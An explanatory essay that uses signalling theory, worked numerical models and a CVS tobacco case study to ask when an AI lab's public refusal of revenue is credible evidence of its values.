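# When an AI lab's public refusal is credible evidence of its values

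## How a costly refusal can reveal what a lab values

AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI systems, earn money by selling them to businesses, governments and the public. Occasionally a lab declines revenue that is on offer or within reach and gives an ethical reason, which is what "refusal" means here. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft cut back sales of facial recognition to American police forces in 2020, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

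A hospital choosing a supplier, an engineer choosing an employer and a legislator deciding how much to leave to a company's own judgement all want to know how a lab will behave when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. They can't directly observe how much a lab would give up to avoid doing wrong, so they have to infer it from what the lab says and does. Game theorists call this hidden trait the lab's type.

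A lab's statements about its values are weak evidence of them. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make falsely as truthfully. Cheap talk works well enough between people who want the same thing. Two friends arranging to meet, for example, have no motive to lie about the place. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that it breaks down once speakers gain by lying, and that honest speakers then suffer too, because listeners discount what everyone says. Labs can gain by lying because staff, customers and regulators all prefer a lab with good values, so a lab without any has as much reason to publish a list of AI principles as a lab that means every word. Reputation and legal penalties keep speakers honest in some settings, but they work badly when claims are hard to check, and claims about what a company would do under pressure are very hard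 to check.

Under certain conditions, actions can be better evidence of a lab's values than statements. A costly signal is an action that informs observers because senders without the claimed trait would lose too much by taking it. Economists and biologists developed the theory of such signals separately, beginning in the 1970s.

### Diplomas and peacocks

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value for the employer and another produces 2. Education does not change anyone's output, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting psychic costs as well as fees and time. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else.

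If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who reaches it earns 2, pays 1.5 and keeps 0.5, which is worse than skipping school and earning 1. A more productive worker who reaches it earns 2, pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is better than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the diploma, so the employer's belief that graduates are more productive is correct, and the diploma is informative even though it taught nobody anything useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Everybody gets the diploma if the threshold is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2, so in both cases the employer learns nothing.

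Spence argues that an honest signal must cost less to those who have the trait. If it costs everyone the same, and everyone faces the same wages, everyone makes the same choice. He adds that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because its cost may track one ability and not another, and that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. His model fits AI badly in one respect. He assumed many applicants who each enter the market only occasionally and have no reason to build a reputation for honesty, whereas a handful of AI labs deal with the same customers and officials year after year.

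Biologists faced the same puzzle in explaining why sickly peacocks don't grow showy tails to attract mates. Amotz Zahavi answered in 1975 with the handicap principle, which holds that the tail is reliable because it is a burden, and a male who has survived while carrying it has passed a test that a weaker male would fail. On this account, an honest signal has to reduce the sender's survival. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which extra display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, so better males display more and females can judge them correctly. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) calls this model nearly identical to Spence's. Grafen nevertheless presented his result as a vindication of Zahavi, and most biologists agreed. The idea that signals are honest because they are a burden then spread through biology and into the social sciences.

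That idea is wrong as a general rule, and relying on it can lead us to misread a company's sacrifices. We can still model refusal using the narrower condition that Spence and Grafen share.

### A lab with an offer on the table

In a simple model, a customer offers a lab revenue R for work that some people would call wrong. (This assumes the work costs nothing to carry out; for a real contract, R should be revenue minus expenses.) If the lab refuses, it expects penalties P, such as a lost licence or an angry government. It also expects a reward B, which includes everything it would gain or avoid losing by refusing, such as new users, loyal staff, friendly investors, public goodwill and protection from lawsuits. The lab's aversion k is the most money it would give up to avoid doing the work.

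Accepting brings in R but obliges the lab to do something it would have paid k to avoid, so the offer is worth R − k to it. Refusing is worth B − P. The lab refuses when B − P is greater than R − k, which rearranges to

R + P − B < k.

The left-hand side is the net cost of refusing, C. A profit-led lab would give up nothing to avoid the act, so its k is zero and it refuses only when C is below zero, meaning that refusing makes money. A principled lab has a k above zero and refuses whenever C is below k. The two types choose differently only when C is between 0 and k. Game theorists call this a separating outcome, and a refusal in this range shows that the lab is principled. When both types refuse or both accept, the outcome is pooling, and an observer learns nothing about the lab's type.

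For example, suppose the contract is worth $200 million, there are no penalties, and the principled lab's aversion is equivalent to $150 million.

| Reward B | Net cost C | Profit-led lab (k = 0) | Principled lab (k = 150) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | accepts | refuses | separating |
| 250 | −50 | refuses | refuses | pooling |
| 20 | 180 | accepts | accepts | pooling |

With these figures, a refusal is informative only if the lab expects a reward of between 50 and 200 for refusing. Above 200, the applause and new customers are worth more than the contract, so any lab would refuse. Below 50, even the principled lab accepts the contract despite disliking the work, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab with no scruples.

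Punishing refusals makes them rarer, but it makes the ones that still happen more informative. If the government adds a threat worth 100, the lab that expected a reward of 250 faces a net cost of 50 instead of a gain of 50. Observers would have learned nothing from a refusal before the threat, but now only the principled lab would refuse. In the first row, however, the same threat raises the net cost from 80 to 180, and the principled lab gives in.

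A real lab's aversion to an act, k, can take any value, not just one of two, and an observer does not know it in advance. A refusal sets a lower bound on k. If a lab refuses at a net cost of 80, its aversion is more than 80, but the refusal does not show how much more, so the lab might still accept if refusing cost 160. If refusing was profitable, the lower bound is below zero and tells an observer nothing useful. When a lab accepts, the cost it would have borne by refusing is an upper bound on k. If that cost was 180, the lab could have no scruples or substantial ones, so acceptance does not prove that k is zero. But a lab that accepts when refusing would have cost it only a net 2 million has shown that it cares very little.

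Every quantity in C is what the lab expected when it decided. A lab may expect a reward of 120 when it refuses, then collect 400 because of unforeseen publicity. An unexpected gain or loss does not change whether the refusal was principled or calculated. But outsiders mostly see the results and have to infer what executives expected, which is where much of the argument over real cases starts. How much a refusal should change an observer's view also depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

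It also matters what counts toward B and what counts toward k. Suppose a company's executives would happily do the work but its best engineers would resign over it. Under these definitions, it is a profit-led lab with a large reward for refusing, because keeping staff is part of B. Someone might fairly object that the engineers are the lab as much as the executives are, and the model does not settle who counts as the company. But to apply the model, a critic or a defender has to name the money or the scruple that they think explains the refusal. The value of k is also specific to a particular act. Spence remarked that a signal can be informative for one job and not another. Similarly, a lower bound on a lab's aversion to building weapons is weak evidence of its aversion to, for instance, selling its users' attention to advertisers.

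In Spence's diploma example, the two groups receive the same wage for the same education, but getting that education costs one group more than the other. In the refusal model, by contrast, both labs lose the same 80 million but benefit differently. The principled lab is spared an act it would have paid 150 million to avoid, while the profit-led lab is spared nothing it minds. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat these as two standard forms of separation, by unequal costs and by unequal benefits. Both require the action to be worthwhile for senders with the trait and a net loss for senders without it.

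### What a lie has to cost

Modellers soon found a problem with Zahavi's version of the argument. Females who chose burdened males passed the burden on to their offspring, which cancelled the advantage of choosing well. Richard Dawkins observed that, by the same reasoning, evolution ought to favour males with one leg and one eye. Grafen's equations were consistent, but Penn and Számadó argue that he and nearly everyone else misread them. The equations concern marginal costs, meaning how much more an extra unit of display costs a weak male than a strong one. They don't determine, in general, the total cost to an honest male. Honest signals were costly in Grafen's model because he also assumed that the lowest-quality signaller has zero cost, which ruled out every solution in which the others have zero or negative costs.

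*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs such solutions for Grafen's game and for another standard one, in which chicks beg their parents for food. In both, signals are honest and free even though sender and receiver have conflicting interests. The paper advises experimenters to measure what an animal would lose by departing from the honest pattern, rather than the cost of honest signals. Penn and Számadó describe an example, Magnus Enquist's model of fighting animals, in which two rivals each announce, at no cost, that they are weak or strong. A weak animal that claims to be strong may scare off other weak ones, but it will eventually have to fight a strong one. If the harm from that fight outweighs what the bluff gains, weak animals tell the truth. Számadó concluded in 2011, and Penn and Számadó repeat, that the cost of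 cheating, rather than the cost of signalling, keeps signals honest.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) went further in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They derived all the cost schedules that keep honest signalling stable in a broad class of games, and found that the honest sender's own cost can take any value. It can even be negative, meaning that the sender profits from the signal whatever the receiver does. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) provides some evidence from an experiment with human participants. It compared the effect of costs to high-quality senders alone with that of trade-offs that differ between good and bad senders, and found that the trade-offs kept signalling honest. Cronk had already warned anthropologists, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, that honest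 signals are sometimes free of cost and that some costs don't make signals more honest.

For refusals, the correction means measuring what refusing would have cost an unscrupulous lab in the same position, rather than what it cost the lab that refused. In the simple model the two costs are equal, at 80 million in the separating case, but they can differ. For example, a lab whose founders never meant to do surveillance work might have hired no sales team for it and built no product, so it could make only 30 million from a surveillance contract. A profit-led lab in its place would have prepared for such work and could make 200 million. If the expected reward for refusing is 120 million, the principled lab comes out 90 million ahead by refusing, while the profit-led lab would lose 80 million and so would accept the contract. The refusal is therefore informative even though the principled lab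 made money on it. I would not rely on this argument without evidence, however, because any company can say that a greedier one would have earned more.

Partial separation between labs that care and labs that do not is more likely than clean separation. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated the evolution of signalling in a standard biological game that could produce either fully honest, costly signals or a mixture in which some senders without the trait signal anyway. The partly honest mixture evolved far more often. If companies behave at all similarly, some refusals will come from labs that do not care, and an observer can only estimate how likely it is that a refusing lab does.

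### Four ways to pay

A signal's cost to the sender can come now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the sender does next. These two distinctions give four kinds of costly signal. Scholars of international relations had long worked with two of them, which James Fearon set out in 1997. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added the other two. In its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

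A lab ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later only if it breaks its word. A public promise never to take a certain kind of contract does this if breaking it would hurt the lab. Suppose the promise alone earns 120 million in goodwill, and the contract is again worth 200 million. If nothing backs the promise, a profit-led lab makes it and takes the contract anyway, for a total of 320 million. Now suppose the lab signs a binding agreement to pay 130 million if it ever takes the contract. It would then earn 190 million by making the promise and breaking it, 120 million by keeping it, and 200 million by taking the contract without promising anything, so the profit-led lab makes no promise. The principled lab values the contract at only 50 million after subtracting its aversion to it, so it makes the promise and keeps it. As in the biologists' argument, the penalty would fall only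 on a lab that broke its promise, and it works without the honest lab having to pay it.

Few labs sign anything so binding. Usually, only the risk of embarrassment and resignations deters a lab from breaking a public promise, and outsiders have to guess how much either would hurt the lab.

Sunk costs are incurred immediately and cannot be recovered. A lab that turns down a one-off contract and loses it to a rival has sunk a cost, because changing its mind the next month will not bring the contract back. Installment costs fall due in the future. A lab that leaves a market gives up sales there every year, and CSET classed Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an installment cost. Quek notes that a sender can stop paying some installment costs unless something locks it in. A lab can return to the market it left, so an observer has to judge how long the sacrifice will last.

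The sender pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back by doing what it said it would. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. A lab that spends heavily on such models recovers the money if it later serves customers who insist on inspection, and loses much of it if it drops the idea. The 130 million in the promise example would also have been a reducible cost if the lab had put it into escrow at the start, to be returned for good behaviour.

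Actual refusals tend to mix these kinds of cost. A lab that announces its departure from a market may lose a deal that was ready to sign, then several years of sales, and then face ridicule if it returns. Quek gives the example of an overseas nuclear base, which a state must first build and then maintain, and recommends considering each kind of cost separately because they persuade in different ways. In four experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and about what the threat had cost it or would cost it, given as 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it clearly more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at 2. If the public judges companies in the same way, small sacrifices will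 win a lab little credit. But the experiments measured what people believe about imaginary countries, so they don't directly show what people should believe about a lab.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of sunk and installment costs in particular. The paper examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that secretly plans to do so has even more to gain from being trusted than a state that does not, so it will accept any fixed loss that the restrained state would accept. The same applies to a profit-led lab that plans to exploit its customers' trust later. If refusing the 200 million contract earns the lab 120 million in goodwill now and another 100 million from customers it can later exploit, it gains 20 million overall, so it refuses just as the principled lab does.

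Patell and Guest also discuss "type shift", a change in the hidden trait that signalling models usually assume is fixed. Leaders leave, and those who remain change their minds. A lab's refusal puts a lower bound on the aversion of the people who ran it that year. Their successors may have a different k, and so may the same people once they are offered ten times as much money.

### Fakes and audiences

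Labs send many signals besides refusals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and how they build it are good for society. These include ethics principles, outside audits and any other visible conduct, even silence, because a company can't choose which of its actions other people will interpret morally.

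Rosenstock sorts signals by how easily a sender can fake them, and treats this as a matter of degree. A slow gazelle would struggle to copy the high leaps that a fast one makes in front of a predator, but harmless frogs do copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use to advertise. When a signal can be faked, a cost can compensate. In earlier work with Cailin O'Connor, Rosenstock modelled players who could apologise after cheating a partner. They found that cooperation could evolve if apologies were costly or hard to fake, and that more of one could make up for less of the other. The result required players who met repeatedly, and some who were willing to accept an apology in the first place.

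A refusal can look more costly than it is because observers may overestimate R, the money the lab gave up. A lab can renounce a product that nobody was going to buy, or a contract it expected to lose. If observers believe the contract was worth 200 million, but the lab privately put its chances of winning it at one in twenty, the real sacrifice is 10 million. With a reward of 120 million, observers calculate a net cost of 80 million and admire the lab's restraint, when the lab has in fact gained 110 million. A ban that leaves a reseller free to supply the same customer has a similar effect. It is therefore worth finding out whether there was a buyer, how close the deal was, and whether the money really went elsewhere before asking what a refusal reveals about the lab's values.

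Rosenstock argues that if a company's internal rules and market push against its ethical principles, those principles can be useless as a guide to what it will do, even when the people who drafted them sincerely intend to follow them. Rosenstock advises looking for reliable dispositions rather than intentions, which nobody can detect. The aversion k fits this advice because it measures how much money an organisation will forgo, without assuming anything about whether a company can have a conscience.

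Rosenstock lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as audiences who may each interpret the same signal differently. An engineer may see a refusal as proof that the lab is a decent place to work. A competitor may see mainly that a $200 million contract is available, and an official whose department wanted the product may see a supplier trying to dictate policy. In the model, B and P are totals over all these people, so a lab can lose heavily with one group while gaining from another. An obvious loss, such as a cancelled government contract, therefore does not establish that C was above zero, because C also depends on what the lab expected to gain from other groups.

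Refusals can become weaker evidence of a lab's values as audiences learn to reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. If customers and employees come to treat refusals as the mark of a good lab and reward them, B rises for every lab that refuses. Once B passes 200 million in the example, the profit-led lab also turns down the contract and can give the same ethical reason.

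## When reputation and customers pay for a refusal

In the refusal model, the reward B is a number that a lab can estimate before it decides. This is true of part of B. For example, refusing may keep a lab out of court regardless of what anyone thinks of its motives. But customers who switch to a lab because they admire it, and engineers who accept a lower salary to work there, are responding to what they believe the refusal reveals about the lab. If they come to think that any lab would have refused, they have less reason to switch or accept less pay. This part of B therefore depends on what observers infer from the refusal, which in turn depends on B.

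Bénabou and Tirole modelled this loop in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) for people who volunteer, vote or give blood. In the model, people do good because they care about the cause, want a material reward, and want to look generous rather than greedy. The mix of these motives varies from person to person, and observers see only the deed. The value of a good image depends on how many people notice the deed and how much it changes their estimate of the person's values.

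### Credit that wears thin

Their reasoning also applies to labs. Suppose half of all labs are profit-led and half are principled, with an aversion of $150 million. The contract is again worth $200 million, there are no penalties, and the only reward for refusing is credit from people who admire principled labs. Let m be what a lab gains from each extra dollar of aversion that observers attribute to it. The credit for refusing is then m times the difference between the average aversion of labs that refuse and the average aversion of labs that accept.

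If m is 1 and only principled labs refuse, the gap and the reward are both 150 million. Refusing costs a lab a net 50 million, so profit-led labs take the contract, and observers are right to trust the labs that refuse.

If m is 2, that belief can't last. A refusal would earn 300 million, which is more than the contract, so profit-led labs start refusing too. As they do, the average aversion among refusing labs falls, and so does the reward. The reward settles at 200 million, where a profit-led lab does equally well whether it refuses or accepts the contract. At that point half of the profit-led labs refuse, and a third of all refusing labs have no aversion to the work.

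If m is 3, every lab refuses. Refusing labs then have an average aversion of only 75 million, the same as labs in general, but the reward for refusing is still 225 million if observers would assume the worst of any lab that accepted.

| Value of esteem (m) | Labs that refuse | Reward B | Net cost C | Chance that a refusing lab is principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | principled only | 150 | 50 | 100% |
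| 2 | principled, and half of the profit-led | 200 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | all | 225 | −25 | 50% |

The more observers reward good values, the less a refusal tells them. In the last row, refusing no longer makes a lab look better than average, and labs refuse because accepting would make them look worse. Bénabou and Tirole call the gain from looking better honour and the loss from looking worse stigma. Stigma matters most when few people have bad values and there are few valid excuses for not doing the good deed, while honour matters most when the deed is rare and heroic. Labs often have an excuse, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent lab accepted a controversial contract or was never offered one. This reduces the stigma of silence, so more of the reputational reward for refusing comes from honour.

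Material rewards blur the evidence as well. In another version of the model, people choose how much to contribute and earn y for each unit. If altruism and the desire for money are unrelated, the weight that observers should give a contribution as evidence of altruism is

1 / (1 + y²σ<sub>y</sub>²/σ<sub>a</sub>²),

where σ<sub>y</sub> measures how much people differ in their desire for money and σ<sub>a</sub> how much they differ in altruism. With no payment the weight is 1. If the two spreads are equal, it falls to 1/2 when y is 1 and to 1/5 when y is 2, because a large contribution may now come from someone who wants the money. Similarly, if some labs need new users far more than others do, a refusal that attracts users may reveal the need rather than the scruple.

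Publicity has a similar drawback when people differ in how much they care about their image. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that once deeds are highly visible, making them eight times more visible only doubles the average reputational incentive. It also cuts the weight observers give a deed as evidence of someone's values to about a quarter of what it was, because they increasingly suspect that people are performing for them.

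Payment can even reduce good behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson in which 238 people had the chance to become blood donors. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent when offered about $7, and 53 percent when they could give the payment to charity. The differences among men were much smaller. The model can explain this if women care more than men do about appearing compassionate, though the experiment did not measure that directly.

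The women's response suggests that a lab could make a refusal credible evidence of its values again by giving away whatever it earned from refusing, but this may not work. Bénabou and Tirole describe a case in which only people obsessed with their image would have a reason to turn down a reward. Turning it down would reveal that obsession to observers, so these people take the reward like everyone else.

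### What people make of good deeds that pay

Experiments suggest that people care about being seen to do good, and that payment interferes with this motive. At Princeton, 161 undergraduates could earn money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Some worked anonymously, while others had to tell the room afterwards what they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves. When they earned nothing personally and worked for a charity they thought their fellow students approved of, the anonymous group averaged 548 pairs of key presses and the public group 822. Adding personal pay raised the anonymous average to 740. The public average with pay was 702, not significantly different from 822.

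Pay likely failed to motivate the public group because it spoiled the impression the students hoped to make. Tiredness does not explain the result, since 26 other students working for large bonuses averaged 1,290 pairs. But the experiment shows what people who do good expect observers to think, not what observers actually think.

In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) asked 162 adults to judge a man who volunteers only to win a woman's affection. Those who read that he helped at a homeless shelter rated his morality at 4.75 on a nine-point scale, while those who read that he helped at a coffee shop rated it at 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally.

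A further experiment is closer to a company's refusal. In it, 145 people rated a shop owner who spent millions to attract customers. His average rating was 5.70 if he gave the money to charity and 6.34 if he spent it on advertising. Reminding people that he could have done the other instead reversed the order, to 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising. Newman and Cain also asked 206 people about a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Gap's morality rating was 7.12 when the description mentioned only the donation, and 5.93 when it added that Gap kept the other half.

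Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the shop-owner experiment with 501 Americans and found a larger gap, 5.28 for charity and 6.76 for advertising. The reminder again reversed the order.

In the refusal model, these observers are overreacting. If any lab would have found a refusal profitable, then a lab's refusal is no evidence of its values and shouldn't change anyone's opinion of it. But Newman and Cain's participants rated a self-interested benefactor below someone who had done no good. Newman and Cain argue that people compare the benefactor with a selfless donor, but don't think to compare a purely selfish man with anyone better. Critics can make the same mistake when they compare a lab that profits from refusing with an imaginary lab that refused at a loss, rather than with the lab that took the contract.

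*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) gives a more charitable account of the observers. It argues that people reserve praise and trust for those who make sacrifices, and regard anyone who claims these rewards without a sacrifice as a cheat. In one of six experiments, 601 people read about a resort owner who cared only about making money and earned the same amount in every version of the story. They rated his morality 6.53 when he cleaned up a beach and advertised it, 6.98 when he cleaned it up and told almost nobody, and 7.15 when he refurbished the kitchen and pool instead. In another experiment, the penalty for volunteering at the shelter disappeared when the man admitted his real motive from the start.

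A lab that says refusing is also good for business should lose less trust than one that presents a profitable decision as a sacrifice. Its candour is some evidence of honesty, but it doesn't raise the minimum aversion to the work that we can infer from its refusal.

### Refusing without checking the price

A lab might seem more trustworthy if it refused before working out what the refusal would cost. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with people who could check the cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. Observers placed more trust in those who helped without checking than in those who checked first, and people checked less often when they knew that others were watching. The evidence is shaky, however, because the one attempt to repeat the study listed in FORRT's online atlas of replications,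 by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, failed.

Game theory still gives a reason to care whether someone checks. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's *Cooperate without looking* (2015) analyses a repeated game in which one player can find out how tempting it is to cheat before deciding whether to cooperate. A player who looks will cooperate when the temptation is small and cheat when it is large. If the rare betrayals would do enough damage, the partner is better off ending the relationship as soon as the player looks, even if the player then cooperates.

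If a lab calculates the net cost of refusing and then refuses, it shows only that its aversion to the work outweighs that cost. There is some reason to expect a lab to refuse even at a higher cost if it rules out a whole class of work before anyone makes an offer and keeps to that rule as the offers grow. But outsiders rarely know what calculations executives saw, and a rule made in advance may cover only work that the lab expected no one to buy.

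### Keeping quiet about a good deed

If publicity makes a refusal look calculated, a lab could try not publicising it. The refusal would then inform only those who discover it, but Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) explain when this can work. In their signal-burying game, senders are of high, medium or low quality. A sender can signal openly, send a buried signal that observers may or may not discover, or not signal at all. Observers who discover a buried signal can tell that the sender hid it. Some observers want to deal only with high-quality senders, while others also accept medium-quality ones. Low-quality senders don't have the means to signal.

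Suppose a highly principled lab would gain 150 million from winning over selective observers, such as experienced safety researchers, and 50 million from winning over everyone else. A moderately principled lab would gain 50 million from each group. Refusing a contract costs either lab 30 million, before counting these gains. A quiet refusal has a 40 percent chance of becoming public.

If selective observers trust only labs that refused quietly, announcing a refusal wins over just the less selective group, which is worth 50 million to either lab. Refusing quietly has a 40 percent chance of winning over both groups. Winning both is worth 200 million to the highly principled lab and 100 million to the moderate one, so a quiet refusal is worth 80 million and 40 million to them on average. The highly principled lab therefore keeps quiet and the moderate one makes an announcement, so the selective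 observers are right to trust only quiet refusals. Keeping quiet can also separate the two labs if the better lab's refusals are more likely to come out anyway, perhaps because more people know that lab well.

Hoffman and colleagues use the game to explain why people admire anonymous donors. A few friends usually find out about such a gift, and they learn both that the donor is generous and that the donor wasn't seeking applause from strangers. A refusal that emerges years later in court documents could be persuasive for the same reason. One that emerges within a week from an unnamed source "close to the company" is less persuasive, because the model assumes that observers can tell a buried signal from an open one, and a planned leak is effectively an open one. A listed company that gives up a large line of business can't bury the decision, since it has to explain the lost sales to investors.

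### CVS stops selling cigarettes

CVS, one of the largest pharmacy chains in the United States, was in that position in February 2014, when it announced it would stop selling tobacco. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said selling cigarettes was inconsistent with the company's purpose of improving health. President Obama praised the decision. CVS removed tobacco from its stores that September, a month ahead of schedule, and changed its name from CVS Caremark to CVS Health the same day.

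CVS estimated that it would lose about $2 billion a year in sales, including other things that smokers bought on the same trip. Most accounts of the decision repeat that figure, but R in the refusal model is revenue minus expenses. CVS put the lost profit at about 17 cents a share, or roughly $200 million a year, which was about 4 percent of its earnings. It might have lost some of that profit anyway, because San Francisco and Boston had already banned tobacco sales in pharmacies and other cities could follow.

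CVS's revenue and share price rose after the announcement, but these gains are little evidence that the refusal made the company money. Total revenue grew from about $127 billion in 2013 to $139 billion in 2014 and $153 billion in 2015, mostly because of prescriptions and its business managing drug benefits for employers and insurers. Like-for-like sales in the front of its stores, where the cigarettes had been, fell in both 2014 and 2015. The shares rose from about $66 just before the announcement to about $96 at the end of 2014, but shares in its rival Walgreens, which went on selling cigarettes, also rose by about a third that year. By the spring of 2019, CVS shares were below $55.

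CVS's motives should be judged by what its executives expected in February 2014, and the company's announcement is some evidence of that. In it, CVS told investors that it had found opportunities to make up the lost profit, and it left its earnings forecast unchanged. Taken at face value, this means the executives expected the decision to cost the company little or nothing. However, only gains that depended on giving up tobacco count toward B. If CVS could have seized the same opportunities while still selling cigarettes, giving up tobacco was a real sacrifice. The executives also had a motive to reassure shareholders, because they were announcing that CVS would give up $2 billion in sales.

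CVS had a commercial reason to stop selling cigarettes. It was opening walk-in clinics and seeking partnerships with hospitals and insurers, for whom working with a pharmacy that sold cigarettes was awkward. Within weeks of ending sales, it was also using the refusal to compete with Walgreens, by offering employers a drug plan that charged patients up to $15 extra for filling a prescription at a pharmacy that sold tobacco.

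Investors seem to have expected CVS to recover most of the loss. If they had expected nothing in return, a permanent 4 percent cut in earnings should have lowered the share price by about 4 percent. It fell by about 1 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is a noisy measure, but it suggests an expected net cost well below $200 million a year. Some gain was foreseeable, though nobody could have known its size. On this evidence, the decision shows only that CVS would give up at least a small amount to avoid selling cigarettes.

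CVS's own researchers later reported that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than others to stop buying them. This finding is relevant to whether the decision did good, but hardly relevant to why CVS made it. In the model of trust in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, how much a good deed benefits others does not affect whether it is a reliable signal.

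### Sincere and well rewarded

CVS's executives may have sincerely wanted to stop selling cigarettes and been glad that it made business sense. In the last row of the table, where every lab profits from refusing, half of the refusing labs are principled, the same share as among labs in general. An observer who thought a lab had an even chance of being principled before the refusal should therefore still think so afterwards. Profiting from a refusal would be evidence of insincerity only if principled labs were less likely than profit-led labs to make profitable refusals.

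But the defence is weaker than it sounds, because it would fit a profit-led company equally well. The claim of sincerity is useful only if it implies something about what the company would have done for a smaller reward. Principled and profit-led labs both refuse when the reward for refusing is large, and they may act differently only when it is smaller, so the best evidence is how the same company acted when it had less to gain.

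For CVS, that evidence is mixed. It sold cigarettes for decades after their dangers were common knowledge, when refusing would have won it fewer hospital partners and less praise. This limits how strongly the people who ran it then could have objected, though Merlo became chief executive only in 2011 and may have minded more than his predecessors. CVS also kept selling alcohol and sweets, so any scruple it had was narrow. On the other hand, it did not bring cigarettes back when the praise had faded and its shares had slumped. But after CVS had advertised its refusal so thoroughly and named itself CVS Health, returning to tobacco would have brought ridicule, so it might have kept to the decision even if its executives no longer cared about the reason for it.

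## How far a refusal should change an observer's mind

CVS might have been sincere or calculating, and most refusals by AI labs leave the same doubt. An observer can still learn from a refusal by estimating how much more often principled labs refuse such offers than profit-led labs do. The observer can then use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how far to change their mind.

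### Updating the odds

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30 percent chance that a lab is principled is the same as odds of 3 to 7. When the lab refuses an offer, the observer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a principled lab refuses ÷ chance that a profit-led lab refuses).

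Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is principled, and that a principled lab would refuse a particular contract 80 percent of the time. If a profit-led lab would refuse it 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4. A refusal then raises the odds that the lab is principled from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 percent. If users and staff reward refusals so well that a profit-led lab would refuse 60 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.33, and the same refusal raises the probability only to about 36 percent.

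Counting labs gives the same answers. Out of 100 labs, 30 are principled, and 24 of those refuse. In the first case, 14 of the 70 profit-led labs also refuse, so 24 of the 38 refusing labs are principled. In the second case, 42 profit-led labs refuse, so 24 of the 66 refusing labs are principled.

An acceptance would also have been informative. Six principled labs accept in both cases, along with 56 profit-led labs in the first case and 28 in the second.

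| Chance that a profit-led lab refuses | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |

An observer's starting belief must equal the average of the two beliefs the decision could lead to, weighted by the chance of each decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives this from the definition of conditional probability. In the first row, a 38 percent chance of ending at 63 and a 62 percent chance of ending at 10 average out to 30. So an admirer who would have forgiven the lab for accepting has no grounds for thinking better of it when it refuses, while a critic who would have condemned it for accepting must give it some credit for refusing.

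People with different starting beliefs can still agree on the likelihood ratio. If it is 4, a critic who began at 10 percent should move to 31 percent, and an admirer who began at 60 percent should move to 86 percent. They still disagree, but only because of what they believed before the refusal. Facts about the contract can help them estimate the ratio but can't resolve that earlier disagreement.

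### Where the percentages come from

In the refusal model, neither type of lab acts at random. A profit-led lab refuses if the net cost C is below zero, and a principled one refuses if C is below its aversion k. The percentages reflect the observer's uncertainty about C, so the likelihood ratio is

P(C < k) / P(C < 0).

A figure of 20 percent for the profit-led lab means the observer thinks there was a one-in-five chance that refusing was profitable. If both types of lab face the same costs, the ratio can't be less than 1, because any net cost below zero is also below k.

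In the formula, the 80 percent figure should also rise as the rewards for refusing grow. A reward large enough to triple refusals among profit-led labs would also persuade some principled labs that had accepted because refusing meant giving up too much. If the refusal rate rises from 80 to 95 percent among principled labs and to 60 percent among profit-led ones, the observer should put the probability that a lab is principled at 40 percent after a refusal and 5 percent after an acceptance. An observer therefore learns more from an acceptance than from a refusal when refusing takes little sacrifice and is widely admired.

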